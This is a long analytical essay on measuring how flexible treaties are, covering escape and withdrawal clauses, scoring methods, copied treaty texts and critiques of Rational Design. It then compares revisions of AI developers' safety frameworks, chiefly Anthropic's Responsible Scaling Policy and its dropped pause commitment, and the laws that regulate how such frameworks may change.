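These one-sided commitments differ in how much notice a change requires, which changes their author may make, and what protection others have if they relied on the earlier version.

| Statement | Notice before a change | Permitted direction | Protection for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation, after the state has joined | None for withdrawal, which takes effect when other parties receive notice | Normally only towards fuller obligations | Any other party can block a wider reservation |
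| US Court declaration of 1946 | Six months | Either | Time to sue; pending cases continue |
| UK Court declaration of 2017 | None | Either | Pending cases continue |
| Binding declaration under the 2006 principles | Depends on its terms | Either, if the change is not arbitrary | Reliance counts against revocation |
| Paris pledge | None | Towards greater ambition; weakening is disputed | None specified |

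Notice is the easiest of the three to code, though the Nicaragua case shows that coders should ask about modification and termination separately. Direction should have at least four possible codes: only stronger, only weaker, either, and disputed. Coders can then mark Article 4.11 as disputed, which is better than making them choose a side.

Judging whether a particular change strengthened or weakened a commitment can be harder than coding the rule. In 2020 Brazil kept its target of cutting emissions to 43 percent below their 2005 level by 2030, but raised its estimate of 2005 emissions from about 2.1 to 2.8 billion tonnes. The same percentage now allowed about 1.6 billion tonnes in 2030 instead of 1.2 billion. A coder who compared only the headline targets would have recorded no change. Anyone comparing successive versions of a company's safety framework would also need to check definitions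 and baselines.

Reliance is the hardest to code from a text, because it depends on what other people did after reading it. Coders can record whether a statement is specific, addresses identifiable people and sets a date, since each of these features makes reliance more reasonable. To establish that anyone relied on the statement, they would need evidence from outside the document, such as another government dropping a lawsuit or a company making an investment because of it.

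## Can one score capture how flexible a treaty is?

By this point a coder would have dozens of answers about a single treaty, covering escape, withdrawal, duration, amendment and reservations. To compare hundreds of treaties, researchers usually reduce such answers to one or a few numbers, and how they do this can change their results.

### Ways to build a score

- **Counting.** The researcher gives one point for each flexible clause and adds up the points. Anyone can check the result, but it assumes that every clause adds the same amount of flexibility.
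- **Weighting.** The researcher gives more points to clauses that allow more freedom. Someone has to choose the weights, usually with little evidence.
- **Factor analysis.** This statistical method looks for items that vary together across treaties and gives them the most weight. The weights come from the data, but they reflect which clauses occur together, not how much freedom each one gives.
- **Separate scores.** The researcher keeps different kinds of flexibility apart, as Baccini and colleagues did with escape provisions and transition periods.

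Factor analysis can produce a misleading flexibility score if negotiators treat two clauses as alternatives. If treaties with an escape clause rarely allow easy withdrawal, the two clauses are negatively correlated, and the method could give one a positive weight and the other a negative weight. If withdrawal got the negative weight, adding a right to leave at any time would lower a treaty's flexibility score.

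### Two treaties that both score 3

Here are two invented treaties. Each has an escape clause, a withdrawal clause and an amendment clause.

| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Escape | With 60 days' notice, a party may suspend one obligation for a year, if a committee agrees that it faces serious injury | A party may suspend any obligation, immediately, whenever it considers this necessary |
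| Withdrawal | Ten years after joining, a party may give two years' notice | A party may leave at any time, with immediate effect |
| Amendment | All parties must agree and then ratify | Each party may rewrite its own obligations by telling the others |
| Simple count | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted score | 6 | 12 |

The weighted score gives each clause one point for existing. It adds a point if the party can use the clause without anyone's consent, another if the party needs no cause that others can judge, and another if there is no delay. All three of Treaty B's clauses get the maximum of 4. In Treaty A, the escape clause gets 1, the withdrawal clause 3 and the amendment clause 2.

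This improves on the simple count, but half of Treaty A's points come from a withdrawal clause that would keep a new member bound for twelve years. If the clause required only a day's notice and had no waiting period, it would still get 3 points.

Another approach is to ask a narrower question, such as how soon a new member could lawfully stop performing an obligation without anyone's consent. The answer is twelve years for Treaty A and the same day for Treaty B. These numbers are meaningful on their own, unlike a score of "6 out of 12", and they suit people who need to rely on the obligation, but they cover only the fastest route.

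### When one clause makes another unnecessary

Suppose Treaty C has a single flexible clause, which lets any party leave at any time with immediate effect. It gets 1 on the simple count and 4 on the weighted score, so it looks more rigid than Treaty A on both, even though a party to Treaty C could be free of its obligations today.

Helfer quotes the legal scholar Richard Bilder, who wrote in 1981 that if a treaty has a short duration or allows easy withdrawal, "there will be less need for other more specific risk management provisions". Treaty C may have no escape clause because nobody needed one. A coder would give it the same zero as a treaty that no party may leave, where a missing escape clause would mean that a government in difficulty had no lawful relief.

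However, a government that wanted to pause its obligations under Treaty C for a year would have to withdraw and then ask to rejoin. So although Treaty C is easier to leave than Treaty A, it may be stricter for a government that wants to stay.

Real treaties raise the same difficulty. According to the 2009 working paper *The Continent of International Law*, 80 percent of COIL's economic agreements and 43 percent of its human rights agreements addressed uncertainty about the state of the world. If uncertainty leads to flexibility, economic agreements should be more flexible. But in Koremenos's earlier sample, escape clauses were much rarer in economic agreements than in human rights agreements. A researcher who measured flexibility by escape clauses alone might reject the theory, even though most economic agreements have a finite duration, which may give governments the flexibility they want.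 The two fields differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't establish whether the theory is right, but the result could easily depend on which clause the researcher measures.

A state may also be able to do more with two clauses together than with each alone, as Trinidad and Tobago hoped when it left a human rights protocol and rejoined with a reservation. Giving one point for withdrawal and another for reservations would not capture this.

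A simple count also gives a zero both to a treaty that bans reservations and to one that does not mention them, although the Vienna Convention's default rules treat the two differently. The safest method is to record a treaty's silence as a separate answer and apply the default rule in a later step, so that a critic can see the legal judgement and change it.

### The same treaties, two different results

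Koremenos's working paper contains a good warning about scores, although it concerns a treaty's completeness rather than its flexibility. In economics, a complete contract states what each party must do in every possible situation. Real contracts have gaps, which courts or arbitrators may have to fill. Koremenos therefore expected less complete treaties to be more likely to delegate disputes to a court or arbitrator.

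The measure of completeness had five ingredients:

- the simplicity of the problem, from 1 to 4;
- the precision of the wording, from 1 to 4;
- the treaty's length;
- whether it has an annex or appendix;
- whether it refers to other international agreements.

When Koremenos added these together, the correlation between completeness and delegated dispute resolution across 142 agreements was −0.027, which is practically zero. When she combined them by factor analysis, the correlation across the same agreements was −0.451, which is statistically significant and accounts for about 20 percent of the variation.

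Units probably explain much of the difference. Koremenos describes a very complete treaty as one with a very simple problem, very precise wording, 15 pages, detailed protocols and references to other agreements. Length apparently enters the sum as a raw number of pages, so this treaty would score 4 + 4 + 15 + 1 + 1 = 25. Koremenos's very incomplete treaty has a very complex problem, very vague wording, three pages, and no detailed protocols or references to other agreements, so it would score 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Length accounts for 12 of the 20 points of difference. A 40-page treaty with equally vague wording and an equally complex problem would score 42 and rank as more complete than either.

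Koremenos takes the factor analysis result as strong support for the theory, because a more accurate measure should reveal a stronger relationship. This is plausible, but the measure includes the complexity of the problem a treaty addresses, and Koremenos had already found that treaties addressing complex problems are more likely to have dispute resolution provisions. Since a complex problem also automatically lowers the completeness score, some of the correlation could arise even if gaps in the text made no difference. It would help to see the result without that ingredient, and the result using a simple sum of the ingredients on the same scale, but the working paper reports neither.

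A flexibility score that added months of notice to a set of yes-or-no answers would have the same problem, since it would mostly measure notice. Researchers who need a single number should also report results for each kind of clause and for at least one other way of combining the clauses.

### Duffield's critique

Even a good score is of limited use if the theory it tests is weak. In *The Limits of "Rational Design"*, Duffield (2003) accepted the Rational Design project's aim of explaining why institutions differ but found serious problems in its framework and evidence.

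One complaint was that the design features were too broad. "Centralisation", for instance, could mean giving a task to a body of all the members, to a small council or to independent officials. Duffield also suggested that precision might be an element of flexibility, which shows how broad that term can be. Another complaint was that the project gave contributors no guidance on measuring uncertainty. International relations always involve some uncertainty, so it can't explain why treaties differ unless researchers can tell high levels from low ones.

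Duffield also objected that cooperation problems result from states' interests, power and beliefs, so they are not the ultimate causes of treaty design. For example, a weak state might be ruined if its strong neighbour cheated, while the neighbour would suffer little if the weak state did. Power then affects how severe the enforcement problem is, and it may separately affect whose preferred clauses end up in the treaty. A study that leaves out power could wrongly attribute this separate effect to the enforcement problem.

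Nine of the project's sixteen conjectures came up in no more than two of its case studies. The editors described eleven conjectures as having strong support or better, but five of those rested on one or two cases. Of the seven conjectures that came up more often, only one had consistent support. That one must be the link between uncertainty and flexibility, so the conjecture that matters most here has better support than the rest in Duffield's count.

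Koremenos and Snidal (2003), in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, replied that they had deliberately limited the project to explicit and observable arrangements, and that a common theory made the case studies more valuable as a set. The limit is reasonable, because coders can only code clauses that states wrote down. The second argument is less convincing, because contributors who share a theory may overlook the same alternatives. Koremenos and colleagues had earlier stressed that they wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, although they later dropped two, one with weak support and one with strong support.

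Much of the critique applies less to COIL, which has a random sample, published definitions and, in its later version, a rule for separating high levels of a problem from low ones. Duffield's point about power still holds, and it is supported by the later study of 2,090 environmental agreements, in which flexibility depended partly on unequal power.

### Copied treaties

*Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied-and-Pasted?* (Allee and Elsig, 2015) questions the idea that governments design each treaty for its own circumstances. It cites a 2008 trade agreement between Canada and Peru whose annexes contain a "Schedule of Colombia". Canada was negotiating with Colombia at about the same time, and someone had apparently pasted in the wrong text.

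The study compared 211 English-language trade agreements between two parties, signed from 1954 to 2009, and counted runs of at least five identical words as shared text. The median agreement took 69 percent of its text from a single existing agreement. Albania's 2003 agreements with Moldova and with Bosnia and Herzegovina were 99 percent the same. The study left out the longest agreements and most annexes, so the figures may not hold for very long texts. The abstract of the published version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the Contents of International Treaties Copied and Pasted?* (2019), reports that at least 100 agreements take 80 percent or more of their contents from one existing treaty.

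Kim (2015) found that two trade agreements share less than 4 percent of their text on average, with a median below 1 percent. This finding and Allee and Elsig's seem to conflict, but both can be right because Kim averaged across pairs of agreements, while Allee and Elsig looked for each agreement's closest match. An agreement that copied 90 percent of its text from one treaty and nothing from 99 others would have an average overlap of 0.9 percent. Allee and Elsig's method is therefore the better test of whether negotiators copied.

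Copying doesn't by itself refute rational design, because states may sensibly reuse a clause that works. In *Boilerplate in International Trade Agreements*, Peacock, Milewicz and Snidal studied labour and environmental provisions in a sample of 348 trade agreements. They found that states reuse wording mainly for efficiency, for instance because familiar text is quicker to draft and negotiate. Differences in power were not systematically important. However, these provisions are often vague and marginal to a trade deal, so powerful states may have had little reason to fight over them. Allee and Lugg (2016) found that the ten agreements closest to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve Pacific countries, were all American ones. Its controversial investment chapter drew even more heavily on earlier American texts. Power may therefore matter more where the stakes are higher.

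The more serious problem for anyone using a flexibility score is that copied treaties are not independent evidence. If 100 treaties exactly copied five templates, with 20 treaties per template, a researcher estimating how common a clause is would have 100 observations but only five separate decisions. Treating the observations as independent would make the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, about 4.5 times too small (√20).

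A court ruling against a clause in one treaty can also affect other treaties that copied it. In 2018 the European Union's highest court ruled against the arbitration clause in an investment treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia. Many other treaties between EU members had similar clauses, and within about two years most member states had agreed to terminate more than 100 of these treaties.

Comparing texts can also help coders. If a treaty copies nearly everything from a template but changes the notice period from six months to two years, the change was probably deliberate. Coders could record such departures separately and give them more weight as evidence of what negotiators wanted.

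### Inferred problems, informal practice and unexpected uses

COIL's coders infer each agreement's cooperation problems, and any mistake they make affects every test that links problems to flexibility. In the working paper, they put 40 percent of agreements in an "other" category, sometimes alongside a named problem, for aims such as spreading norms. The list of problems therefore misses something in many agreements. Koremenos guards against mistakes mainly by using background research and separate coders for problems and clauses. For about half the agreements, Koremenos also asked a specialist whether the coding of complexity made sense. The paper does not report how often the specialists disagreed.

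A score based on treaty text also misses the informal practices in Helfer's typology, so researchers should present it as a measure of formal flexibility only. COIL has a selection problem too, because it omits informal agreements, such as those among the Group of Seven. Governments that want the most freedom may avoid making a treaty at all, so their arrangements would never enter the sample.

Governments also use clauses in ways that drafters did not expect. A score based on the text of GATT Article XIX, for example, would not have changed as compensation fell out of use. Coders can keep a dated record of how governments use each clause and compare it with the score. They should not revise the score to match practice, because they could no longer tell whether the text had any effect.

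### Twenty years of tests

Toscano-Valle, Sianes and colleagues (2022), in *Can the Rational Design of International Institutions Solve Cooperation Problems?*, reviewed the quantitative research that followed the 2001 project. They found 161 studies in one database and kept 21. Ten supported Rational Design, and eleven supplemented it with other explanations, such as domestic politics, power or earlier agreements. Flexibility and centralisation were the most studied design features and had the most support. Uncertainty was the most studied cooperation problem.

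This moderately supports the theory, but the ten supportive studies are not all independent, since Koremenos wrote three of them. The review's search terms also included "Koremenos" and phrases such as "rational design", so it may have missed critics who use other terms. The review cites Allee and Elsig's work on copying as contrary evidence but apparently does not include it among the 21 studies.

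Deciding what counts as support is also difficult. The review counts Baccini and colleagues' study of trade agreements as support for the theory on flexibility, although the study's result for recent democracies did not fit the theory.

According to the review, none of the quantitative studies examined distribution problems, although one of the three original conjectures about flexibility concerns them. More recently, Wang combined mechanisms from rational design, treaty ratification and the spread of policies between countries, and found support for most of them in 319 trade agreements from 1960 to 2015. Wang studied competition rules, however, so the result may not apply to escape or withdrawal clauses.

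All 21 studies in the review looked for correlations across institutions, and none focused mainly on change over time. A stronger test would follow the same governments through successive treaties and check whether they add or remove particular clauses when their uncertainty changes. Comparing the treaty texts would help separate the clauses they rewrote from those they copied.

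## How can AI developers change or set aside their safety frameworks?

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in less than three years. Researchers can therefore compare successive texts by one author, which quantitative studies of treaties have seldom done. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as current.

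### How Anthropic changes the text

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), changes are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. The Board of Directors approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that appoints some of the directors. The Trust can object to a change but can't veto it. Anthropic must publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log.

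Outsiders may therefore get no notice. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. That was slightly stricter, but an hour's notice would have been enough.

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version, with a commitment to pause if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Less detailed safeguard requirements; longer interval between tests |
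| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; threshold for automated AI research split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the threats that security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite, without the commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; statement that Anthropic remains free to pause |
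| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research; new rules on who sees unredacted reports |

Five of the eight revisions took effect within 134 days in 2026. The change log explains the smaller revisions better than the largest, version 3.0. The entry for version 3.4 lists five changes and gives reasons for several, while the entry for version 3.0 is two sentences and a link to a separate post. For version 3.1 and each later one, Anthropic published a marked-up comparison with the previous text, but it did not do so for version 3.0.

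The number of revisions is a poor measure of how much the commitments changed, or in which direction. Version 3.2 gave the Trust more power. Version 3.4 reduced the number of employees who must receive unredacted risk reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. It also required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in the public version.

Version 3.3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* narrowed the threshold for novel weapons in one respect and broadened it in another. In version 3.0 (2026), the threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In version 3.3, a model must be able to stand in for scarce specialists, which is a harder test to meet. But the threshold now covers more kinds of weapon, because their consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19.

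Version 3.4 also clarified that the threshold for automated AI research requires progress at twice the fastest rate reached before AI tools made much difference. Suppose that earlier rate was 10 points a year on some scale, and that progress would now have slowed to 5 without the tools but stays at 10 with them. The tools have doubled the rate of progress, but the threshold requires a rate of 20. Anthropic reasons that in such a case the trend might continue, and it wants the threshold to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration.

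### Changes made when a rule began to matter

Several revisions came just as a requirement was becoming difficult or expensive to meet. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported that it had not followed it to the letter in a few cases. It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It left basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests, and it did not design the tests in one area to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk. Version 2.0 then extended the deadline to six months, on the ground that a tight schedule made tests rushed and less useful.

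In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which are meant to stop people from misusing a model to make weapons or stealing its weights (the numbers that make up the model). In the same month, Anthropic changed its safety framework, in version 2.2, so that ASL-3 security did not have to address threats from employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of ordinary users, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that danger.

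The third case concerns a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have had to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. But Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and promised similar reports for more capable models.

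The seemingly convenient timing doesn't prove bad faith. A company learns most about a rule's defects when it has to apply the rule, so honest corrections and self-serving changes would often come at the same time. Outsiders can compare the texts but usually can't tell which kind of change was made.

### Departing from the policy without amending it

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the dangers of its models and its safeguards against them. Under version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with that description or track and report noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. A departure that it tracks and reports is therefore not a breach. The company must make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it makes no similar promise about temporary ones.

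The public may not learn of a departure for up to about seven months. A Risk Report can leave out events from the 30 days before its publication, and the next report may come six months later. Anthropic also decides which departures are noteworthy.

This arrangement applies to the practices described in Risk Reports. If employees think Anthropic has broken the policy itself, they can report it anonymously. The company must investigate, and must promptly tell the Board about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it "may" tell the public. About once a year it commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were good.

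Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, much as a state does under a self-judging clause. The officer also proposes amendments, approves development and deployment decisions, and receives reports of breaches. As a check on these powers, staff can take a report to an executive who does not answer to the officer, and a Board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer's conduct. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised to try to clarify any unintended ambiguity in the next version, so a private interpretation would eventually become public.

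At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer normally approve a Risk Report and then share it with the Board and the Trust. But the Board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if marginal risk "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. The marginal risk argument is that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already create most of it.

This rule gives the Trust a veto that it lacks over amendments. That is a real safeguard, but the policy does not specify who decides whether an argument played a major or only a supporting role. If Anthropic relies even partly on marginal risk and judges the industry-wide danger to be high, it must also publish an analysis of its competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation.

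### From emergencies to competitors

The first version gave Anthropic far less room to justify risks by pointing to its competitors. To avoid a "race to the bottom", Anthropic (2023) measured the danger of a model against a world without other companies' language models, so a competitor's dangerous model would not make an equally dangerous one from Anthropic acceptable. The company could still imagine loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it.

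| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What other developers must have done | Created an emergency, such as a threat of imminent global catastrophe | Passed, or come close to passing, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, so as to pose a serious risk to the world | Nothing; Anthropic promises less from the start |
| Effect on Anthropic's commitments | It may loosen its restrictions substantially | It may lower its required safeguards | It must do more if it has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safeguards |
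| What Anthropic must do | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | Publish an analysis of marginal risk if it relies on one, with approval from the Board and Trust if the argument is a major one |

The clause in version 2.2 was in a footnote to the rule on amending the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, calls it an "escape clause" and traces it to the second version of the policy. The clause replaced one triggering emergency, which might never happen, with another that was quite likely in a competitive industry, since a single careless developer could bring it about.

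Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Before, Anthropic promised strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them. Now it promises weaker ones and must raise them in two situations, both of which concern models able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends when it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
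- **Every relevant competitor has strong safeguards.** Anthropic must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary until it can.

A third provision requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could do so at similar or lower cost, but does not require any delay.

The duties to delay depend on evidence that may be hard to get, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. The second duty also doesn't apply if even one competitor is careless.

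### What happened to the commitment to pause

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay deployment whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet the safety requirements for them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Under version 2.2, if Anthropic was training a model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, it would pause until that security was in place. If temporary measures could not adequately reduce the risk from an existing model, it would take the model out of use or delete its weights.

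Version 3.0 removed these promises. Under it, Anthropic would keep its existing ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did, but stronger measures, such as security against theft by the most capable governments, moved to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic set out its other plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

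The Roadmap is also easier to change than the policy. The Board must approve amendments to the policy, but the policy requires Anthropic only to share the Roadmap with the Board and the Trust. Anthropic promises to try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because the company cannot reach it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives the old wording of goals that Anthropic has completed or meaningfully changed. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic archived its goal of building an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, which it had finished nearly three months before the target date.

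The old pause commitment was explicit, though some people describe it as only implied. Version 1.0 contains the words "we commit to pause the scaling". But the commitment was conditional in practice, because the same document gave the Board power to change it and later versions added the clause about competitors. Much of the later dispute comes from readers weighing these provisions differently.

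Anthropic dropped the commitment by amending the policy, so it did not have to show that a competitor had met the footnote's conditions. Version 3.0 even notes that the situation it was written for, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones go ahead, "has not yet arisen". A detailed clause on when a company may lower its standards does little to restrain the company if it can replace the whole document.

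### Anthropic's reasons

In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that the overall danger depends on every developer, so if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published with the new version, including that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic took precautions anyway, but its uncertainty made it harder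 to persuade other companies and governments to act.

Anthropic had also expected governments to help with the strictest safeguards, but federal action had been slow. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

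According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also argued that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This is a good argument against attaching very large consequences to a company's own judgement. The new policy reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because crossing the threshold for automated AI research can still trigger outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and, if Anthropic is clearly ahead, a duty to delay.

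### Objections and replies

Williams and Freund at first worried mainly that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulation, probably more than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and releases the model anyway. A pause would also have shown governments that a leading developer took the danger seriously enough to give up money.

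Williams and Freund reply to this objection that Anthropic was never very likely to pause alone. It could have kept the promise and either fallen behind or used the competitor clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer that Anthropic dropped the promise openly and published more about its risks. They also point out that it did not lower any existing safeguard.

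This reply is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise, but whether it would have is in dispute. A promise can change what a company does before it has to decide whether to keep it, for instance by making it invest earlier in safeguards that would let it avoid a pause. Anthropic says the old policy had this effect, because the need to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous content. The Roadmap is meant to create similar pressure, but Anthropic would face only some embarrassment if it missed one of the goals.

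Another objection concerns trust. Many people had understood the policy as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. Some critics go further and argue that a company has not made a commitment if it can withdraw it whenever keeping it becomes unattractive. Anthropic can fairly answer that it always said the policy would evolve. But in version 1.0 it told readers to expect mostly "incremental" changes, such as a new safety level or a modified test, and removing the central promise was not incremental.

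Williams and Freund also fear that other companies will cite Anthropic as a precedent for weakening their own frameworks, but won't publish more in return. They think Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises without giving up much, such as promising to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or to get Board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review required only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.2 partly addressed this objection by letting the Trust request an external review.

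Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. This complicates the argument about pausing, because Anthropic held models back nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. Since version 3.1, its policy has expressly stated that the company may do so when no rule requires it.

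But this pause covered only release, not development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that pausing development would be neither feasible nor desirable, and called instead for laws to slow it down. Amodei described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hoped to formalise over time. Until it does, outsiders have no written condition for judging when such a pause should end.

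### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also make some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version it published in April 2025, covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, but only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
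- judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's version 2.2, which did not require the company to remain more careful than its competitor. Even so, if the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the last condition with very modest ones. Its own judgement about overall risk would then be the main limit on how far it could lower its safeguards.

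OpenAI can make such an adjustment without amending the framework. When someone proposes a change to the framework itself, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. As at Anthropic, nobody outside the company's own structure has to agree.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a broader reservation. The company regards some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them, and says that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It lists no steps it must take before relying on this reservation.

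Suppose a competitor releases a model that has hardly any safeguards and could help an amateur make a biological weapon. OpenAI could lower its requirements after meeting the four conditions. Google DeepMind could decide not to apply some of its safeguards, and its framework would not require it to announce the decision. Anthropic would still be committed to maintaining its ASL-3 protections. It would need approval from the Board and the Trust if it relied mainly on the competitor's behaviour to justify taking a greater risk.

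### Can developers really change their frameworks at will?

A company can change its framework at will if it does not have to get outside consent, state a cause or wait. The frameworks impose almost no such requirements, but governments have begun to add some.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Voluntary, but tied to binding duties in the EU's AI Act |
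| When a developer changes its framework | It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change | Largely the same as in California | It must record what changed and why, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days |
| When it does not follow its framework | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | Possible fine if it has also broken the AI Act |
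| Outside consent to a change | Not required | Not required | Not required |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. They must review it at least once a year, and it must cover listed subjects such as risk thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and internal governance. The law lets developers decide how strict most of these measures are. New York's legislature originally passed a more demanding version of the RAISE Act, but later amendments brought it close to California's model.

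These laws treat changing a framework differently from disobeying it. Suppose a developer's framework requires a particular test before each release. If the developer skips the test and releases a model on 1 March, it has broken its framework and may face a penalty. If it deletes the requirement on 28 February, it can apparently release the same model on 1 March and has until 30 March to publish the new text and its reasons for the change. The law therefore requires the developer to give reasons for a change, but not to get consent or wait before acting on it. A false justification could still be unlawful, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

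The European code goes somewhat further. Developers that sign it, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, commit to proceeding with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for this but must explain them to the AI Office. Following the code is one way to show compliance with the AI Act, so a signatory that deleted its safeguards would have trouble showing that it still met its legal duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models that break the Act up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

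These duties may not apply to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that the public knows best. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and the Responsible Scaling Policy leaves any additional requirements to such documents. The policy also uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, not as SB 53 defines it. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 covers, Anthropic could amend the Responsible Scaling Policy without triggering the law's 30-day rule, and could depart from it without breaking the duty to comply. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to what the company tells the public about either document.

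## Which treaty categories fit a framework that its author can rewrite?

COIL contains only agreements between at least two states, so it would exclude every AI developer's safety framework. A coder comparing frameworks with treaties has to keep COIL's questions but drop that requirement.

COIL also excludes texts that are too vague for anyone to check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as a whole would pass that test. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, and someone could check whether it did. But it also promises to "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry, and nobody could prove that it hadn't. It makes more sense to apply the test to each passage and code those that fail as "not checkable". Otherwise, promises that can't be checked could make a framework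 look strict.

Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic published the first one in 2023, so a project could code every version of all twelve companies' frameworks instead of drawing a sample. Many of the companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, so, like copied treaties, the texts are not independent evidence. The project should link the versions of each framework so that it doesn't count Anthropic's nine versions as nine separate frameworks.

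At least one dataset, AGORA, already includes a framework that its author can rewrite. AGORA collects AI laws and policies, and its entry for the *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* gives 18 December 2023 as the date of both proposal and enactment. The gap between these dates shows how long other people had to object to a bill, but it may be zero for a company's own document, so a coder needs other questions to find out who had a say.

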